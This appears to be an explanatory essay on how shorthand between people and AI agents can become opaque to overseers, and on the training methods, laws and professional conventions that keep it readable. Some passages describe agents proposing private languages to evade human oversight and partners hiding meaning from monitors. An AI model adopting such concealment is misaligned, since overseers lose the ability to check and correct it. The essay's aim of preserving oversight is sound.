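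It is reasonable to expect that a person in the team would make it harder for agents to adopt a code like "@D8fB", since they would have to teach it to someone who may forget it. However, none of these experiments tested whether an outsider could understand shorthand that a person and a model had developed together. The readable worlds in Emergence's experiment also show that agents can remain intelligible without any person among them. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiment, mixed pairs developed more human-like vocabularies than pairs of models, but even the labels that human pairs invented would have meant nothing to a stranger.

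## What does an overseer lose when the shorthand becomes opaque?

An overseer who misreads a team's messages may approve work that needed correcting, while readers who picked the wrong tangram only missed out on five cents. According to Schmidt Sciences, when people can't read what AI agents write to each other, it becomes harder to detect cheating or collusion, trace how the agents reached an answer, and let a person take over from an agent. All three also matter when one of the partners is a person. Nobody seems to have published a case of such a pair's shorthand misleading an overseer, but the invented shop with its "cold orders" can show how it might happen.

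### Mistakes that look like agreement

Suppose the developer uses "open complaint" to mean any complaint that the shop hasn't resolved, but the agent treats a complaint as closed once the shop has replied. Every night the agent reports that it has archived the cold orders, and the developer says "good", even though some of those customers are still waiting for their money.

A colleague who knew the rule might notice that one of these orders didn't belong in the archive. To anyone else it looks like any other old order, and the log records only agreement. Such a mistake can last because the two meanings usually lead to the same action, as happened with "pos 1" in SHRDLURN. In the laboratory, researchers could count mistakes without understanding the names because they knew which picture was the target, but overseers at work seldom have a known right answer to check against.

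### Familiar words with a new meaning

The developer told the agent it could treat a refund as "checked" if the amount matched the order. Months later, the shop's manager reads in a report that all refunds have been "checked" and assumes someone confirmed the customers were entitled to them. The sentence makes sense with either meaning, so the manager has no reason to ask what "checked" means.

The manager would at least know to ask about a code such as "@D8fB". If m is the chance that an overseer fails to understand a term, and d is the chance that the overseer notices, then

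chance of an unnoticed misreading = m × (1 − d).

As a made-up example, suppose the manager never understands the code but always notices the failure. Then m and d are both 1, and the result is 0. If the manager misreads "checked" 40% of the time and notices only one misreading in 20, the result is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The code would score as far more opaque on a test of outsiders' accuracy, but "checked" would do more damage to the manager's judgement.

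### Handing the work to someone else

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what it costs to take over work without its history. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 software repairs and gave the unfinished work to another agent. The second agent always received the files and the original task. In some runs it also received the first agent's full record or notes about it. When both agents used the same Qwen model, the results were:

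| What the second agent received | Typical number of actions and observations | Tasks solved | Typical length of first prompt (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% | 7,200 |
| Files and full record | 41 | 52.5% | 87,000 |
| Files and free-form notes | 53 | 51.4% | 9,800 |
| Files and notes with fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% | 10,000 |

The missing history mainly made the work take more effort. With two of the three models that took over, the notes did not clearly raise the share of tasks solved. Agents that had only the files needed the most steps when the first agent had just changed something in response to a failed test, because the files didn't show what had failed. A person taking over from a coding agent would have the same difficulty and would read more slowly.

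These agents either had the history or didn't, whereas opaque shorthand leaves a successor with a history that is hard to use. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to that situation by testing short notes. In 56 small games with hidden rules, one agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after playing four times. This gap disappeared when each new agent received the complete record. Where the gap was largest, 70% to 82% of it disappeared when the writers could consult the complete record, with their notes still limited to 300 characters.

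Liu points out that a handover can fail because the writer never understood the task, or because the writer understood it but failed to convey it. Shorthand causes the second problem, but the results mostly concern the first. Liu did come across the second while preparing the games, when several notes that stated every rule were of little use to another model until someone reworded them.

### Who decided, and who can translate

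The agent asks whether to handle the large refunds like last week's, and the developer answers "usual". The agent pays 40 refunds, one of them for $9,000. An auditor later finds both messages in the log but can't tell what the developer approved. "Usual" may have meant "pay them all", in which case the developer made a bad decision. Or it may have referred to a standing rule that the agent should ask before paying more than $5,000, in which case the agent broke the rule. If the developer hadn't replied, the auditor would also have to work out whether the two treated silence as consent.

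The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, their authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The shop could name the developer as its reviewer and still be unable to show what the developer had reviewed.

The auditor could ask the developer and the agent what "usual" meant, but would then depend on the parties under review to explain the evidence. The developer might mistakenly recall a later version of the rule. The agent might no longer have the original conversation and infer a plausible meaning from the same log the auditor is reading.

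*How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) discusses a related problem in designing a system to help people understand discussions in groups with a shared history. The more the system interprets for its users, the more they rely on its judgements. To understand a group's norm, they may need to know how it is worded, what each member took it to mean, and what the members eventually agreed on. A glossary entry for "usual" might give the auditor only the first of these. The proposed system finds and organises information and leaves the conclusions to people, but an auditor would still rely on it to find the conversation that mattered.

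### Saving effort or hiding something?

The developer and the agent used "usual" because it was quicker and worked for them, not to mislead anyone. The auditor's confusion was a side effect. In deliberate concealment, the partners choose wording because the overseer can't understand it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the overseer receives a complete glossary, with no effort from the partners. Only partners who wanted to hide something would then have to find another code.

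The messages alone may not reveal the motive, because both can produce clipped phrases, new codes and familiar words with new meanings. Bayes' rule shows what an overseer can learn from a message m:

P(hiding | m) ÷ P(saving effort | m) = [P(m | hiding) ÷ P(m | saving effort)] × [P(hiding) ÷ P(saving effort)]

If partners would be equally likely to write "usual" with either motive, the first ratio on the right is 1, and reading the word doesn't change how suspicious the overseer is. Partners who are good at hiding would try to keep that ratio close to 1. The overseer would need other evidence, such as whether the partners explain themselves when asked and whether their explanations fit what they did.

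Both motives appear on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) classified 518 posts about new languages in *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, and found that 166 proposed a language to save tokens and 59 proposed one to evade human oversight. The researchers could sort the posts because they described the proposals, but an overseer can't count on a team's working messages to include such descriptions. It is also unclear how far the agents came up with the ideas themselves.

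Overseers can also be too suspicious. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compares the alarm about Moltbook with an earlier panic over Facebook bots that were supposedly building a secret language. An overseer who treats every odd phrase as evidence of a plot will waste time and may stop useful work. But an overseer who has grown used to not understanding an honest team is less likely to notice if its members start hiding something.

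### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires records and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. These rules normally wouldn't cover an agent that maintains a shop's software. Under *Article 12*, the Act's record-keeping rule, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article doesn't state that anyone must be able to understand the entries.

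Articles 13 and 14 come closer. Article 13 requires that the organisations using a system, which the Act calls deployers, be able to interpret its output. Where relevant, the system's instructions must also describe how deployers can "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to monitor the system, "correctly interpret" its output, and override or stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14's aim of reducing risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include record-keeping, so keeping a log does not replace having an overseer who understands the output.

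A log that nobody can understand might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 12, but it would be hard to reconcile with the article's purpose, since nobody could use it to identify a risk. It would probably also breach Articles 13 and 14 if overseers needed it to interpret the output. This is an inference from the wording, because the duties don't apply yet and no court has ruled on the question.

The rules also fit shorthand poorly. Providers have to meet most of them when they design a system and write its instructions, but a pair develops its shorthand afterwards. The developer's "usual" is also not the system's output. *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. If six months were enough for that purpose, a deployer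 could delete the conversation that defined "usual" while the partners were still using the word.

Authorities can demand more than the log. *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu) requires providers to supply proof of conformity in an official EU language that the authority easily understands, though for logs they only have to give access. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets the EU's AI Office order explanations of systems under its supervision. *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, a standard that shorthand such as "we did the usual" is unlikely to meet.

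The same regulation, published in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They now apply from these dates:

| Systems | Duties on logs, transparency and oversight apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 isn't among the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these start in December 2027 at the earliest, so its effect before then is unclear. Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New shorthand in an agent's saved notes would probably not count as such a change. Technical standards may eventually specify what a usable log looks like. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*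 (2025), only one of the harmonised standards had appeared as of October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

### When opacity may be tolerable

Shorthand can be harmless even when outsiders can't read it. Most patients can't read a surgeon's notes and aren't harmed by that, although shorthand has caused errors in medicine and aviation. Surgeons learn their terms from a whole profession, so a hospital can ask another surgeon to read the notes. The shop has no one else to ask what its developer and agent mean by "usual". This matters most on a long task with results that are hard to check, when a second opinion may be the only safeguard.

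Overseers can also judge what a team does and ignore how its members talk. KC and Budathoki could do this because official tests for every software repair showed whether the second agent had succeeded, even if its notes were unreadable. Where good tests exist, this is a strong reason to leave the shorthand alone. The shop could likewise search its archive for orders with open complaints, if somebody outside the pair knew about the exception. On a task that lasts for weeks, the result may come too late to help, and an overseer may have to judge the plan from messages alone. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations, found that people bring consequential, hard-to-reverse work to AI. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones, which gives the partners more chances to develop shorthand.

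An overseer could instead learn the shorthand. Boyce and colleagues' readers did better when they followed a game in order, and Liu's new agents lost nothing when they received the complete record. But the full record in KC and Budathoki's experiment was already about 87,000 characters long, on tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. A person overseeing several teams for months could hardly read everything. Working alongside one team would be faster, but the overseer might then pick up the partners' misunderstandings along with their vocabulary.

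The remaining objection is that explanations take time and may not be true. If an explanation takes c minutes, and without it there is a probability p of a misreading that costs L minutes to put right, the explanation is worth writing when

p × L > c.

Suppose c is one minute and p is 1%. If a misreading wastes ten minutes, explaining saves an expected 0.1 minutes, so the partners should keep their shorthand. If it wastes a working day of 480 minutes, explaining saves an expected 4.8 minutes, so they should explain. Mistakes on long tasks tend to waste more time because later work builds on them, so opacity is easiest to defend for quick work that people can undo.

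This calculation assumes that the explanation is accurate. Schmidt Sciences makes a similar assumption when it suggests that agents' messages can show how they reached an answer. Requiring a particular format doesn't guarantee accuracy. Liu told agents to record their evidence or keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, but this changed little. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, notes with fixed headings were no better overall than free-form ones. On a long task, an overseer may be unable to check most of an agent's stated reasons. But if the agent writes that it paid the $9,000 because the developer had approved refunds of any size, the auditor can at least look for that approval.

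## Which training methods keep a learned protocol readable?

Overseers would depend less on explanations if they could read the partners' working messages. Developers can train the AI partner to use words that outsiders understand. Most research on how to do this uses teams of small artificial agents, because they develop private codes quickly and researchers can rerun the training with one thing changed.

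### Why a reward for success lets language drift

*A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the usual experiment, a reference game between two artificial agents, a sender and a receiver. The sender's symbols mean nothing at first and acquire meanings only because training rewards both agents when the receiver picks correctly.

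That reward doesn't favour any particular meanings. Suppose the sender starts to swap "red" and "blue" in every message, and the receiver swaps them back. If s is the sender's rule, r the receiver's rule and σ the swap, then for every object o

r(σ⁻¹(σ(s(o)))) = r(s(o)).

The pair picks the same objects and earns the same reward as before, but anyone else who reads the messages will confuse the two colours.

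Agents that start out using English can gradually drift away from it. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists three forms of drift from earlier experiments. Grammar can disappear, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change their meaning, as when "an old teaching" meant an old man. An agent's actions can also stop matching its words, as when it agreed to one trade and carried out another. A reader will notice missing grammar but may not realize that a word has changed its meaning or that an agent's actions no longer match its words.

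Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that the same freedom exists when developers reward a language model only for correct final answers. The expected reward on a question x is

P(correct | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(correct | x, z),

where the sum covers every possible piece of reasoning z that the model might write first. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer, so it can become arbitrarily unlike human language at no cost. If a model instead learns to imitate example texts, training also scores the reasoning, which limits the drift. A small Llama model trained for correct answers to school maths problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The proof is about reasoning, but the argument should apply to any message that the reward ignores. It shows that drift is possible, not that it always happens. In Sullivan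 and Koller's experiments, models drifted more with this reward than with imitation when the task required behaviour that the original model couldn't already produce.

### Tying messages to human language

An early remedy was to give the sender a second task in which words keep their usual meanings. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) combined a picture-guessing game with practice at labelling pictures with their conventional names. The agents still learned to communicate perfectly, and many of their symbols matched ordinary labels.

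Lu and colleagues measured the cost of several remedies in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the German, so the English was free to drift. The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference text:

| Training | Change in German score | English |
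|---|---|---|
| Reward for the German only | +11.3 | Fell by 10.2 |
| Same reward, with the French-to-English agent frozen | +5.3 | Unchanged |
| Reward plus imitation of human translations, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | Drifted |
| Reward plus imitation, weight 1 | +11.7 | Drift stopped |
| Reward plus imitation, weight 5 | +9.0 | Drift stopped |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | Preserved |

Limiting the length of the English only slowed the drift, and its score still fell by 6.0. The most successful method, seeded iterated learning, repeats a short cycle:

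1. The program copies the current agent, called the student, to create a teacher.
2. The teacher trains for task success for a short time, and its language may begin to drift.
3. The teacher translates many sentences, and the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. The student becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

The short imitation phase filters out the teacher's oddities, because the student learns regular patterns more easily. In most cycles, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles early and continued with the task reward alone, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving, so the cycles have to continue for as long as the agents train for success. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues,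 2020), a follow-up, combined the cycles with imitation of human text, because imitation alone could collapse late in training and the cycles alone made the agents worse at predicting human text.

These agents were tiny by today's standards. For language models, *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists three options but gives no results for them: penalizing movement away from the original model, freezing some of its layers, and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. The frozen translator above illustrates the risk, because its English stayed intact but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

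Imitation needs examples, and people rarely produce enough of them for agents that play millions of rounds. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, had language models play the game instead and recorded what they wrote in each situation. Their method, LangGround, then trains new agents that send each other lists of numbers. Besides the task reward, it uses a penalty:

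penalty = Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

Here c is the agent's message, h is a numerical representation of what the language model wrote in the same situation, and cos again measures similarity. The agents performed about as well as without the penalty and learned to communicate faster. However, their messages are numbers that an overseer can't read directly. A program looks up the recorded sentence closest to each message, and any information missing from that sentence stays hidden.

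Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, kept the comparison with language-model text but compressed each message to 32 bits, compared with 8,192 for LangGround. In a simple pursuit game, their agents finished in 4.5 steps on average, compared with 5.3. In a harder version, increasing the pressure to compress gradually, instead of applying it fully from the start, shortened games from 9.62 steps to 8.71. The messages' match with the model's wording fell from 0.65 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is within the margin of error. By the researchers' figures, the agents still used 32 bits per step and saved bits only by finishing sooner, although the researchers describe the result as a more compressed protocol. Neither team asked people to read the messages, and similarity to a model's wording doesn't establish that people can understand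 them.

Another option is to teach the agents a small language outright. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues wrote rules that turn what an agent sees into a short description, such as the direction of the prey. The agents learned to produce these descriptions while they learned the game. They beat agents that invented their own codes on all five tasks, averaging 1.19 words per message. Learning the language helped even when the agents couldn't send messages, probably because it taught them which features of the scene mattered.

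Toquebiau and colleagues also built teams from agents that had trained separately. Those with the taught language lost only a little of their success, while agents trained in the style of LangGround lost about as much as some with no link to human language. When the researchers inserted a message that prey was to the north, the agents became more likely to go north. Readability did not reduce performance here, but somebody had to write rules for every task, and the agents could talk only about what the rules covered, so they could not have coined a term like "cold orders".

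### Limiting messages to a few meaningful tokens

People could learn a machine's code more easily if it had few symbols and similar symbols meant similar things. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose from a small set of tokens, each with a position in an abstract space. In a game where a parent searches for a lost child on a 9 × 9 grid, the agents ended up with nine tokens, each covering a patch of the grid. Tokens close together in the abstract space tended to refer to nearby patches.

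The researchers also penalised agents for exceeding a message budget. In a simulated road junction where cars can't see each other, agents that sent unrestricted lists of numbers succeeded 99.7% of the time. The success rate fell to 95.9% when agents sent tokens instead, and to 93.1% when they could send tokens only about 30% of the time.

Karten and colleagues then tested the tokens with 76 people, who played both parent and child with an agent. Half used the meaningful tokens and half used arbitrary labels with no relation to each other. Nobody told them what the tokens meant. The parent took an average of 12.74 steps to find the child with the meaningful tokens and 13.64 with the arbitrary ones. The advantage was clear only when the person was the child and chose a token to send, not when the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token. This is discouraging for overseers,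 who mostly read messages rather than send them. Participants responded faster with practice, but their teams did not clearly find the child in fewer steps.

In another experiment, 126 people each drove one car through the junction. They succeeded 74.6% of the time when the agents sent every message, 80.1% when the agents sent half and 79.1% when the agents sent 30%. They also reacted fastest with half the messages. A program had translated the messages into warning signs on the screen, so the experiment didn't test whether people could read the code. It is evidence that people do better with fewer messages, though an overseer might need some messages that a driver doesn't.

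### Changing partners

In the tangram game, a private name stopped saving effort when the director met a new matcher. Training an agent with many partners can create the same pressure toward shared language, because a code that only one partner knows will often fail with the others. Lu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Agarwal and others, who used a population of agents to keep each member close to the common language.

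But partners who train together can all learn the same private code. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, trained ten speakers and ten listeners as a population. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, the listeners picked the right picture about 95% of the time, averaged over every pairing. Yet the similarity of two pictures was hardly related to the similarity of their messages, so working out one message would have given a person little help with the next. All the agents trained in the population, so the experiment doesn't show how fixed pairs would have compared or what was lost by changing partners.

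A partner that never learns the code, such as a person or a language model that doesn't change during training, would put more pressure on the agent to use ordinary words. The agent might still learn to speak plainly to that partner and use the code with everyone else, much as people change what they call things depending on who is listening. To prevent this, the agent must not be able to tell which partner will receive the message. Off-belief learning also gets separately trained agents to agree, but it does so by controlling how they interpret earlier moves rather than by rotating partners.

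### Rewarding an outsider's understanding

None of these methods gives an agent credit because an outsider understood a particular message. A simple objective that did so would be

J(m) = S(m) − c · |m| + w · Q(m).

S(m) is the chance that the partner understands message m, |m| is its length in words, and c is the cost per word. Q(m) is the chance that an outsider understands it, and w sets how much this matters. Vaduguru and colleagues trained for success and brevity, which resembles the case where w is 0.

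Here is the shop's "cold orders" example again, with invented numbers. The partner understands each version with a probability of 0.98, and each word carries a penalty of 0.02. An outsider's probability of understanding is 0.2 for "cold orders", 0.6 for "old orders without complaints" and 0.9 for "orders unchanged for 90 days with no open complaint".

| Message | Words | J when w = 0 | J when w = 0.2 | J when w = 0.5 |
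|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold orders" | 2 | **0.94** | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| "Old orders without complaints" | 4 | 0.90 | **1.02** | 1.20 |
| "Orders unchanged for 90 days with no open complaint" | 9 | 0.80 | 0.98 | **1.25** |

The private name wins if the outsider counts for nothing. When the partner understands two versions equally well, the longer one is better if

w > c × extra words ÷ increase in the outsider's chance.

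The four-word version therefore scores higher than the private name when w exceeds 0.02 × 2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1, and the full rule scores higher than the four-word version when w exceeds about 0.33. A weight between these two values favours a brief name that outsiders can mostly follow over repeating the whole definition each time.

The result depends on which reader stands in for the outsider during training. A reader that keeps learning will pick up the code and stop being an outsider. A fixed model avoids this problem but may not fail on the same messages as people, as CLIP's weak match with human readers showed. The reward must also depend on whether the reader recovered the right meaning. Rewarding the reader's confidence would favour words like "checked", which outsiders misread without noticing.

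Sullivan and Koller argue that keeping a protocol readable must eventually reduce performance. They proved that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They also cite DeepSeek, which penalized a model for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. The text became more readable, but the model performed worse.

However, the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it measures how much a model differs from people rather than how hard its language is to read. If people usually get a question wrong, a model that always answers it correctly has drifted by this measure, even if its language hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the model gave people's faulty reasoning and then the right answer, the reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to. That is true, but the model could instead give correct reasoning in plain English, which would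 be readable even though it differs from what people usually write. The gains from seeded iterated learning and from the taught language suggest that, at least on small tasks, a readable protocol can also work better.

### Decoding messages afterwards

Overseers can also leave the training alone and try to translate the resulting protocol. Karten and colleagues cite *Translating Neuralese* (2017), in which Andreas, Dragan and Klein interpret an agent's message by its effect on a human listener. People already use translators for language models' prose. In an example reproduced by Sullivan and Koller, one translates "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" as "Only owners can merge."

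Vanderplaetse and colleagues' program, Automated Semantic Rules Detection, looks for rules in a code without a translator:

1. It groups the messages by a property of the pictures, such as the shape of an object.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, it treats them as one pattern.
4. It discards positions that never change in any group, because they can't distinguish one picture from another.

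In one set of messages about pairs of simple shapes, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The program found patterns in the other three that showed, for example, that both shapes were filled in, but none that showed how the shapes were arranged. The listeners picked the right picture only 23.5% of the time, so the speakers may never have conveyed the arrangement.

The program can find only properties that an analyst has listed, and it works best when separate parts of a message have separate meanings. With the photographs, communication succeeded about 95% of the time, but one speaker's rules matched whole sequences of symbols to single ideas, such as skateboarding. Rules like these don't help a reader interpret a sequence that isn't on the list.

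A decoder that predicts behaviour perfectly may still miss part of the meaning. Suppose two agents in the shop use the codes K3 and K4, and the receiver archives the order after either one. A decoder that predicts the next action will translate both as "archive" and never make a mistake. But K4 might also mean that the receiver should refuse a refund if the customer writes again. The difference only shows up if the customer does write again, and the decoder's tests may not include that case.

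A message's meaning can also depend on earlier messages. At Karten and colleagues' junction, cars announced themselves on arrival and then sent messages only at key points. They sent the same token whether they were about to move or brake, which suggests that the receivers relied partly on memory. A decoder that matches each token to a location would recover the car's position but not what the receiver inferred from the sequence.

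Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, consider translating private codes unreliable and test individual terms instead. Two agents judge whether a term applies to each of the same series of events, and their answers go into a public record. If they contradict each other rarely enough, the term joins an approved vocabulary, which the agents must use for important decisions. This reduced disagreement by 51% among fine-tuned language models that moderated online content. However, the method also shrinks the vocabulary. In a simulation where one agent's meanings had partly drifted, disagreement fell from 7.4% to 2.1%, but on average only 2.6 of the six terms passed.

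This test shows that two machines agree, not that a person understands them. An overseer could take the place of one agent, but a pair might not use a private label often enough in a year for the test to approve it. With the simulation's settings of a 5% limit on contradictions and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 52 comparisons without a contradiction to approve a term.

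## Which working rules keep shorthand readable, and how can a team check?

Most teams can't retrain the model they work with, but they can agree on rules for writing shorthand. Doctors, pilots and card players needed such rules long before AI, because other people depended on reading their shorthand correctly. Some of their rules worked much better than others.

### Banned abbreviations in medicine

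A doctor who abbreviates saves time but slows the reader down. *No BLT* (Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman, 2026) cites measurements in which using an acronym instead of the full phrase saved the writer about 20.5 seconds, while a reader needed an extra 12 to 84.5 seconds to decipher it. Even at 12 seconds each, two readers together lose more time than the writer saved, and a hospital note often has many readers.

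Some readers never work out what an abbreviation means, and others settle on the wrong meaning. Harshe and colleagues collected acronyms that puzzled staff at their institutions, and they list two, AVCOOBTC and WOALS, as unknown. For four years, people thought one patient had cerebral palsy because of the letters "CP", which the original writer had used for "cleft palate". Staff can preserve such a mistake by copying old notes into new ones, and an AI system's saved memory can preserve it too.

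Serious harm from medical abbreviations is rare. Harshe and colleagues cite figures from a US reporting programme for medication errors, where abbreviations played a part in 29,974 incidents between 2004 and 2006, or 4.7% of the total. In 18,153 of these reports, it was clear which abbreviation was involved. About 95% of the 18,153 described a risk, or a mistake that never reached a patient, and 54 described actual harm. Thirty of the 54 involved "U" for "units", which can look like a zero, so that "10U" is read as 100.

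The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a warning about abbreviations in 2001 and a "Do Not Use" list in 2004, according to its *Facts About the "Do Not Use" List/Prohibited Abbreviations*. Besides "U", the list bans "QD" for "daily" and "MS", which can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. It also bans writing doses as "5.0 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point will read it as 50 mg.

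Hospitals found even this short list hard to follow, and the share that complied fell from 75.2% in 2004 to 64.2% in 2006. *Adding to 'do not use' list requirement is dropped* reports that the Joint Commission stopped requiring each hospital to choose three more abbreviations to ban. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) removed the list as a separate requirement for hospitals from January 2026, though it may remain in the guidance for inspectors. Hospitals must still standardise their terms and abbreviations.

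The Joint Commission doesn't publish a list of approved abbreviations, so hospitals choose their own. Harshe and colleagues found that "AA" means "Alcoholics Anonymous" on a Florida hospital's approved list and "acute appendectomy" on an Idaho hospital's. Staff at both hospitals could follow their own rules and still misread each other's notes.

A list of banned terms also misses the ones that people make up. Toomath and Hibbert (2025), in *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, counted 350 different abbreviations in 200 letters from an Australian hospital. About half of the abbreviations appeared only once. Toomath and Hibbert suspect that individual doctors invented many of the rare ones, which would make them much like the private names that a pair invents.

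They then emailed the junior doctors about the risk to patients and explained how to set up a software prompt for 11 abbreviations. When a doctor typed one of these, the program offered the full phrase, which the doctor could accept by pressing Enter. In 200 later letters, the 11 abbreviations appeared 43.6% less often. But by their figures, all the other abbreviations also fell by about a third, without any prompts. The email therefore probably explains much of the change, as Toomath and Hibbert believe. They had no control group, didn't know how many doctors used the prompts, and checked only once, so the effect may not have lasted.

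A randomised trial they describe gives better evidence about software. Myers and others divided 59 junior doctors into three groups. The software made one group write out any banned abbreviation before saving a note, corrected the abbreviations automatically for the second, and left the third alone. All three groups then used fewer of these abbreviations in their handwritten notes, but the doctors who had to make the corrections themselves improved most. Penn Medicine quotes Myers as suggesting that correcting an abbreviation yourself may help you remember the rule. The third group may have improved because its members worked alongside the others. An AI partner that silently expands a person's shorthand would make the record clearer, but the person might learn nothing from it.

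Writing out an abbreviation helps only if the reader knows the full term. Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, randomly gave 60 heart failure patients medical text with ten terms either abbreviated or written out. Average comprehension was 62% with the abbreviations and 95% with the full terms. It was 20% for "HF" and 100% for "heart failure". But only 53% understood "myocardial infarction", compared with 37% for "MI", and the difference was not statistically significant. Patients who didn't know the full term needed a plainer one, "heart attack".

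### Standard phrases and readback in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers learn a fixed set of phrases in training, so two strangers can use them immediately. Pilots must read back the parts of an instruction that matter most for safety, such as a new altitude or permission to enter a runway. The controller listens and corrects any mistake.

Two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. One crew had received its route but not permission to take off. The co-pilot read the route back and added that they were "now at takeoff". The controller thought the plane was waiting in position and answered "OK", but the plane was already accelerating. Aviation authorities later reserved "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. In other messages, pilots and controllers say "departure".

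In Tenerife, the co-pilot had read the instruction back, as the rules required. Readback catches misheard words, but the problem there was what a phrase meant. Readback works well when both sides already have the same definitions. If the developer in the invented shop writes "usual" and the agent answers "usual, understood", they still don't know whether they mean the same thing by it.

Standard phrases also don't help a crew that doesn't use them. Avianca Flight 52 ran out of fuel near New York in 1990, and 73 people died. The crew had asked controllers for "priority" but had never declared an "emergency". Accidents like these show that unclear wording can be deadly, but we can't use them to count the accidents that the rules have prevented.

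### Explaining agreements in bridge and Hanabi

Bridge players describe their cards to a partner through bids, and many pairs give certain bids special meanings. The laws allow this, but the pair must make its agreements available to the opponents. Partners usually carry a card that summarises their system, and opponents can ask about a bid during the auction. The answer must include both what the partners have formally agreed and what they have learned from playing together. The partners don't have to explain what an opponent could work out from general knowledge of the game.

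If a player departs from the agreed meaning of a bid often enough for the partner to expect it, the new meaning becomes part of the agreement. The pair must disclose it too, even if they never discussed the change.

In bridge, a bid is normally explained by the bidder's partner. At major tournaments, a screen separates the partners, and each explains the pair's bids to the opponent on the same side. The opponents can later compare the two explanations. If an explanation doesn't match the cards a player held, the official presumes that the explanation was wrong, not that the player made a mistake, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as the pair's written system. An honest pair therefore has a reason to keep its notes up to date.

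Disclosure doesn't stop people who want to cheat. In 2015, players who studied videos of championship bridge matches worked out that a leading pair had been signalling through the position of the tray that holds the cards. Opponents couldn't have asked about the signal because they didn't know it existed.

The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, goes further than bridge requires by publishing and teaching its conventions, so anyone can study them. Fukushima and Puphal compared two non-overlapping collections of games from the website where this community plays. Players in both collections relied on convention in almost the same situations, with a correlation of 0.97. The convention gap was also similar, at 26.2 percentage points in the first collection and 27.6 in the second.

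These players convey a great deal in a single hint, and an outsider can look up what it means, so shorthand can be dense without being secret. But nobody in this research tested how long a newcomer must study to follow a game, and an overseer with five teams to check may not have that time.

### Rules for a team with an AI partner

Nobody seems to have published a trial of such rules in teams that include an AI system, so the advice here rests on these other fields and on the experiments with shorthand. A team could put the rules in the agent's instruction file and let the agent do most of the tedious work.

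Partners should define a new term before they use it. *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records* cites a study in which over 90% of surgical notes contained an abbreviation and none defined one in full. Voxelurn enforced the rule by refusing to run a command until someone had defined it. A coding agent could ask what "cold orders" means before it archives anything, and check its reports for labels it has never explained. The rule fails if the definition contains other terms the reader doesn't know, such as "myocardial infarction", or if it stays in a conversation that a summary later replaces.

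The definitions therefore need to go into a glossary, with dates. The shop's might look like this:

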